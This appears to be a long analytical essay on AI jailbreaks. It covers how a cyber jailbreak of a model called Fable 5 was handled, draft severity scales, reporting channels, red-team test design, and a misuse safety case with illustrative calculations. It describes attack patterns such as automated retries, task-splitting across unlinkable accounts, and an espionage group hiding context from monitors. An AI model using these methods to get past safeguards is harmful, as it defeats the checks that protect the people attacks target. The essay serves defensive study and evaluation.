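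The burden falls on honest users whose requests score between 40 and 70. Mowshowitz estimated that roughly 5% of ordinary queries set off Fable 5's safeguards at launch, a figure that covers biology and AI research as well as cybersecurity. Even so, it is about 100 times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Hughes set off the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and was switched to Opus 4.8.

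Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only into the margin, and narrow or universal if it unlocks dangerous behaviour. The company classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

These categories are harder to apply than they sound. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to long tasks that use tools. Anthropic nevertheless stated on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It presumably thought the institute's method worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but outsiders cannot easily check what threshold it used.

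A narrow jailbreak can also be enough for an attacker who can get the other steps of an attack from a free model.

### The price of the fix

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls because of the earlier safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

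A 99% block rate would offer less protection against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The figure also applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier stops others.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The new classifier did block the technique, so her first prediction was wrong if that counts as a fix. Her second was largely right, because the classifier also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

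Anthropic changed its policy in September 2026 with the release of Fable 5.1, which lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. The model still blocks such searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. It also blocks exploits. Any customer can therefore get most of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to obtain in June.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 also blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

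### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed the June crisis partly on the lack of a common way to rate jailbreaks. Developers had no agreed basis for deciding what to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to intervene. In early July the company published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

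| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

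The first two axes describe what the attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Graders add the four scores and convert the total to a level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, graders stop and assign level 0.

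Graders can raise the level that the formula first gives if they think it underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another one.

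*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates 4, and a demonstration of a common database attack taken from tutorials rates 0.

Another example concerns Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, and rates the jailbreak's capability gain as high. If the model did the same thing today, the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

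This approach makes sense for measuring uplift, and it supports Anthropic's position in June. If weaker models could produce everything Amazon's technique extracted, the technique would rate 0. The rating depends almost entirely on which tools the graders compare against and how hard they test those tools.

The comparison could also become circular. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with the same weakness. Each can rate its own jailbreak 0 because attackers could get the same help from the other company's model. If both do, neither has a serious jailbreak to report, even though attackers can now do something that was impossible before either release. Graders could avoid this by comparing jailbreaks only with tools that attackers would still have after all the affected companies had fixed the problem.

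Adding the scores can also give the same total to two jailbreaks that few people would consider equally dangerous. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known trick that gives novices slightly more than free tools do might score 1 for gain, 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, a total of 10. A confidential technique that gives experts major help with many kinds of attack might score 4, 4, 1 and 1, also a total of 10. Graders may raise the second technique's level, but they don't have to.

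Anthropic has not published a revised version. In late November 2026 it still called the scale an early draft, although it had begun using the four axes in its own safety reporting. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, which does not rule out jailbreaks one level lower.

### How the scale treats a patient attacker

When Anthropic first outlined its criteria on 30 June, it said that a jailbreak requiring a lot of skilled prompting and many retries would score low for ease. This is reasonable for a person typing into a chat window. A technique that works 2% of the time takes an average of 50 attempts, and most people would give up, but a script can keep retrying until it succeeds.

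In the July draft, the rating depends instead on how much human effort and skill the attack takes once the attacker knows the technique. Under that wording, a grader could give an unreliable technique a high score if software does all the retrying. The two descriptions can therefore lead to different ratings for the same jailbreak.

Unreliable output also lowers the score for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones. In hacking, though, a program can often run an exploit and immediately check whether it worked. An automated attacker with a 2% success rate could therefore lose points on two axes for a weakness that hardly slows it down.

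Another problem is that a jailbreak's discoverability score can change even if the model doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute spent months developing its automated search for jailbreaks. A technique like that would score zero while it stayed confidential, but its score would jump to the maximum if somebody leaked it. Developers would therefore have to grade an unfixed jailbreak again if it became public.

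Counting retries in the developer's favour is somewhat reasonable, since failed attempts can lead to bans. But how much bans hinder an attacker depends on the provider and the price of new accounts, not on the jailbreak. Reporting how many attempts and accounts an automated attacker needs for one success would be more informative.

Anthropic already tests its safeguards against an attacker of this kind. In one evaluation, an attacking model without safety training gets 400 calls to the protected model. The attacking model learns which requests the safeguards blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Results from such tests could supply the missing information without a new method.

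The four axes also leave out what the jailbroken model can do. Hughes compares a customer service chatbot with an agent that controls a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be harmless in the chatbot and disastrous in the agent. Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and partly inspired Anthropic's scale. US agencies long used these scores to set repair deadlines, but the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet. The government has since adopted a different approach that considers such factors.

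CNAS had proposed a different scale a few days before Anthropic's, with axes for universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task with tools. The CNAS scale would therefore give more weight to a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a sustained campaign.

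### Who grades a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreak reports about their own models, mostly by unpublished rules. A developer that advertises how well its models withstand outside tests has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. It may also fear that a written record of the danger will help someone sue it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale, but want other companies to join the work and extend it beyond cybersecurity.

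They also describe how hard it can be to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that prevent them from discussing their findings, even after the company fixes the problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

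After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel with looser terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a secrecy agreement. Submitters can also tell other affected companies, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure, since Anthropic needed to reassure the government about cybersecurity in particular.

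They propose that every developer accept reports all year and publish its grading rules. A researcher who disagrees with a grade should be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports. It would notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The proposal is modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the problem well but has a professional interest in more outside testing.

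A clearinghouse might have prevented much of the confusion in June. Officials received an alarming report that no independent body had graded, and they issued their order about a day after Jassy's call. The comparison with weaker models, which turned out to be central to the dispute, came from Anthropic, the company under suspicion. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond.

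Government graders might not be neutral either, especially when the administration is in open conflict with the company. An independent body would avoid both conflicts of interest, but it would need developers' cooperation and enough expertise to judge their claims. Hughes suggests the security organisation OWASP, which is already working on a broader scoring system for AI flaws, a project he helped to found. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers do not have to respond to these reports.

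## How the attackers in tests differ from those in real incidents

Most of what researchers know about jailbreaks comes from attackers they designed themselves. The table compares the eight cases by the seven features of an attacker. If a case involved several experiments, the table describes the main one.

| Case | Goal | Access | Skill | Query budget | Persistence | Tools | Other accounts or models |
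|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 suffix attack | Any compliant reply to a listed request | Parameters of open models, messages to closed ones | Machine learning | A few messages per request to closed models | None after a failure | Gradient search | Open models to rehearse on |
| Twelve defences | An output or action set by a benchmark | Design of the defence, confidence scores of filters | Expert research | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Each failure shapes the next attempt | Search programs | Models that write and grade attacks |
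| Public challenge to Anthropic's classifiers | Detailed answers to eight questions | Chat window with automatic grading | Mixed | Over 300,000 chats by all participants | Up to seven days | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Jailbroken Claude models | Correct multiple-choice answers | Messages | Jailbreaks mostly from bounties and professional testers | Ten ways of asking, best one kept | None | None in the main test | None |
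| AgentHarm | A completed task in a simulation | Instructions to an agent | One known jailbreak, slightly adapted | Usually one attempt | None | Simulated tools for the target | None |
| GTG-1002 | Intelligence from about 30 organisations | Customer access to a coding agent | Professional hacking | Thousands of requests, until banned | Probably weeks | A program running several agents, plus hacking software | Several accounts |
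| Split tasks across accounts | Programs assembled from parts | Ordinary requests | Tasks split in advance by researchers | One or more tries per part | Retries from new accounts | Not specified | Accounts that nobody can link |
| Claude Fable 5 | Flaws in test code and scripts to check repairs | Public model | Professional security research | Not published | Rewording after a refusal | Not published | None reported |

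Only the GTG-1002 case was a crime. The researchers who found the Fable 5 jailbreak worked much as testers do. One espionage group is a poor guide to criminals in general, so the comparison below also draws on smaller incidents from 2025 and 2026.

### Advantages that few real attackers have

The 2023 suffix search needed a copy of the model, which customers of a commercial service do not have, so its success rates on open models overstate the danger to such a service. They also understate the danger from open models, because removing a model's trained refusal is easier than searching for a suffix.

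Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers details of most defences. Giving attackers this information also overstates the danger, though perhaps not by much, since their search usually beat one defence without it.

Feedback probably makes a bigger difference. Anthropic's public challenge gave participants feedback through automatic grading, so its result overstates what a novice could do alone. The overstatement is smaller for hacking, because attackers can often check their results themselves.

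Most tests also leave out account bans, and how much this overstates the danger depends on the price of a new account. If the UK AI Security Institute's automated search had lost one account per 1,000 queries, it would have needed 660 replacements. One forum seller said he had paid $4 for a key, and at that price the replacements would have cost about $2,640. That would not stop a well-funded group, although finding 660 working keys might be harder than paying for them.

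Finally, most tests don't account for developers fixing their safeguards, so a success rate measured in one week overstates how useful the jailbreak will be over several months.

### Limits that real attackers ignore

AgentHarm's attacker sends one message and accepts the result. Real attackers rephrase and try again, as the hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies reportedly did, so single-message tests understate the danger.

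Tests with a single account understate the danger from attackers who can spread their work over several accounts, as GTG-1002 did. A monitor that performs well on one user's complete history may never receive such an attacker's complete history.

Testing one model alone understates the danger if another model can do the parts that the first one refuses. If a weaker model could have done the whole job, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, the test overstates the danger.

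Chatbot tests usually understate the danger because they leave out tools. Models that refuse harmful requests in conversation don't always refuse to carry them out when they have tools, and attackers can automate their own part of the work.

Tests built around openly malicious requests can also badly understate the danger. A high refusal rate on forbidden questions does little to predict how a model will respond to requests that honest users make too, such as the small jobs GTG-1002 gave Claude.

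The effect of a test's goal is harder to determine. In most tests, the attack ends when a judge approves a piece of text. This overstates the danger if the text is wrong or adds little to what the attacker already had, but understates it if a real attacker could reach the same goal by asking something else.

The size of these errors depends on the attacker and the harm, so they do not simply cancel out. Nobody has measured them all on the same model. The US standards agency NIST lists the difficulty of emulating threat actors as a key challenge in its guidance on misuse. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, responded that the uncertainty may be so large that such estimates should not guide decisions.

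### Is the problem too vague to measure?

Rando and colleagues think jailbreak research has a more basic problem, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore use a language model to judge the replies, and its judgements can be wrong. An attack that works on the target may also cause an error in the judge, so that the attack is counted as a failure. A defence that uses the same judge as a filter will get a perfect score by definition, even if it lets through harmful replies that the judge can't recognise.

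It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Someone who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful reply but learns nothing new. Developers of commercial models often change them without notice, and other researchers then cannot repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones. But they warn that typical attacks can become less successful while the worst ones still work, and that rare successes matter more as models become more capable.

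The best reply is that testers rarely need a general definition of harm. A program can check whether an exploit runs, and an expert can list what a useful answer about a particular weapon would contain. Testers can also compare what attacks cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that costs differed more than a hundredfold among four models tested under identical conditions, and that attacking Grok 4.5 in its weakest subject cost only $24. A different judge would probably not erase so large a difference. Still, these figures cover only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so the concern about the worst case remains.

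Rando and colleagues partly accept this reply. They think demonstrating an attack on a poorly defined problem is valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

### Would simpler tests help?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) share many of these concerns in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They propose that researchers test one kind of harm at a time, on open models that others can run, with goals that a simple program can check. For example, a program can detect a slur much more reliably than it can judge whether a reply is harmful.

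They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. This would help researchers interpret failed attacks, which may mean either that the model is secure or that the attack is weak. Researchers studying image classifiers could check by letting the attacker replace the entire picture. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure showed that the test was faulty. The same check does not work for language models, because automated attacks on them often fail even with no limit on the text. In the hidden-input test, researchers know that a successful input exists because they created it, so a search that fails to find one was too weak.

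Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders, who had broken many published defences for image classifiers, were unlikely to do the same for language models because the tests would take too much time and money. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defences later that year. But several of these researchers worked at leading AI companies, so most university researchers may still lack the time and money for such tests.

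Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to simpler tests, which is that these could widen the gap between research and real attacks. Real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as the model. They may also find weaknesses that no researcher thought to include. People discovered without automated searches that simple rewordings could get past most leading models of the time. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same complaint about research on image classifiers.

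Simpler tests are useful for comparing search methods but poor for estimating danger, since a model that refused to reveal a secret key in a test might still have helped GTG-1002. Schwinn and colleagues sensibly present these tests as an addition to realistic testing.

### Is the model the right thing to test?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that misuse usually depends on context the model does not have. A phishing email may mention only a deadline and a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. To reliably refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any email.

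Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as scanners that check incoming email, belong outside the model. They want testers to find out what the best models let attackers do, so that defenders get an early warning. They also want testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. They would give this work to third parties, because a developer has little reason to look for attacks that it cannot prevent.

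Later events support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They gave an automated cyberattack, from gathering information about a victim to stealing data, as an example of a capability that called for early warning. The following year, GTG-1002 had Claude do most of the work in a similar sequence while hiding the context that would have revealed the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected misuse to be easier to detect from an account's history than from single requests. Anthropic did catch the group through its sustained activity, although this method is much weaker when attackers use accounts that nobody can link.

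Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right, because outside defences work better against some harms than others. Email scanners can stop a phishing message in seconds, but no comparable defence exists for a new pathogen.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly want hard limits on what AI systems can do, even when someone tries to get around them. Developers could set these limits through the training data, changes to the model itself, or controls on the finished system. A model that lacked a dangerous ability would be safe from jailbreaks aimed at that ability, whatever story the user told. But removing an ability is difficult: Scale AI's testers recovered some of the biology knowledge that researchers had trained a model to forget.

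Narayanan and Kapoor see some role for model safeguards. They support training models to refuse requests for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual abuse images of children.

Engineers in other fields usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. For example, engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Work on advanced AI is mostly upstream, meaning it considers what a model might do in any setting. Jailbreak tests are mostly upstream too. To estimate risk from their results, a developer also needs to know who the attackers are, what they want and how long they will keep trying.

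### Principles for testing safeguards

The leader of the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team recalls in *Safeguards in 2025+* that the team spent much of its time in 2024 testing how hard it was to extract harmful information with jailbreaks. In February 2025, the institute proposed a broader process for developers.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to first state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The developer then lists its safeguards, including those that stop people from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep attackers from using it at all, and those, such as regular repairs, that keep the rest effective.

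Next, the developer collects evidence from human testers, automated attacks and fixed sets of prompts. Outsiders should run some of these tests or review the results. The developer also plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks can make old results outdated. Finally, it explains to outside reviewers why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The process does not specify how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) describes the remaining problem as choosing what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

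### A safety case based on the attacker's time

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice in their example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

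The developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester gets over time. Testers can reword requests, split them into parts, use other AI models and look for jailbreaks on black markets. The developer scores each answer by how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's, so an answer ruined by the jailbreak scores low. Testers also get credit for information they piece together from harmless-looking questions.

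When a tester would have lost an account to a ban, the developer tells them and adds time to their record, but lets them keep testing because a real ban would reduce the time they spend looking for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team could not use.

Some test rules deliberately favour the attacker. Testers can choose the easiest requests first, whereas a novice needs answers in a useful order. Testers can also submit answers repeatedly and see how each one scored. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, because a bad answer can set back a real project, but Clymer and colleagues prefer to overestimate the risk.

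The developer next estimates how the extra time affects an attacker's chance of success. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be a novice's chance after $t$ days with the unprotected model, and let $Q$ be the number of requests the novice makes per day. If getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes $E(r)$ extra days, the chance with safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$, follows from

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

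A novice can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up first.

To calculate the yearly risk, the developer needs the number of attempts, $a$, the expected damage from each success, $D$, and the distribution of how long people keep trying, $f_T(t)$. The expected damage is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success in the situation under study. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected model and subtracts the value of $R$ for a world without the model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

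### The calculation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Sixty give up after 30 days, too early to succeed even with an unprotected model. Thirty continue for 90 days and ten for 180.

People using the unprotected model make one useful request per day. Their chance of success is 0.2% after 45 days, 0.4% after 60, 1% after 90, 2% after 120 and 4% after 180.

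The safeguards add half a day of work to each request. On average, one in ten requests also leads to a ban, and getting a new account takes five days, which adds another half day per request. Each day of useful work therefore takes two days, so someone who continues for 90 days makes 45 days' progress.

| Situation | Chance after 90 days | Chance after 180 days | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
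|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.08 | |
| Unprotected model | 1% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Safeguards, new account takes five days | 0.2% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Safeguards, new account takes no time | 0.4% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In the third row, for example, the expected number of successes is $30\times0.002+10\times0.01=0.16$. The safeguards prevent about 87% of the successes that the unprotected model would add. If attackers can replace accounts immediately, the added risk triples, although the jailbreaks work as well as before. A developer with a limit of 0.1 added successes per year could release the model in the first situation but not the second.

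Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a system for grading the severity of jailbreaks, based on capability gains, scope and ease of use. Grading a single jailbreak can help a developer decide which one to fix first, but the risk from the whole service also depends on how many people try to jailbreak it, how easily they can replace accounts and how quickly the developer responds.

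In the same example, the attacker's chance of success depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose a universal jailbreak becomes public on the first day of a 90-day attempt and removes all the delay. If the developer fixes it after 30 days, the attacker makes 30 days' progress before the fix and another 30 days' progress in the remaining 60 days. The chance of success is then 0.4%, compared with 0.2% if the jailbreak had never appeared and 1% if it were never fixed.

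Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with their own example numbers. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a policy of improving the safeguards or restricting access within one month would have been fast enough. Anthropic met a similar deadline with Fable 5, which returned with a new classifier less than three weeks after its suspension (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

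A month is much too long for some cyberattacks, such as the ShinyHunters thefts, which took less than two days. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast attacks as an open problem. Their method also works less well when there are many ways to cause the same kind of harm, because a fixed set of requests may not represent them all.

A developer could also use the calculation to compare the benefits of a stricter classifier with those of the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Faster software repairs could lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and better preparation could reduce the damage if it does.

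Some of the estimate's inputs are little more than informed guesses. Nobody knows how many people attempt a particular crime each year, for example, and doubling that number doubles the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions make it less likely that the risk is underestimated, but too many of them could lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily.

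The example also assumes that safeguards only slow attackers down. Some novices might stop after one ban because they fear the police, while a state-backed group could hire more people and carry on. To assess the danger from a group like GTG-1002, a developer would need new estimates for attackers with professional skills, more money and AI agents that do much of the work.
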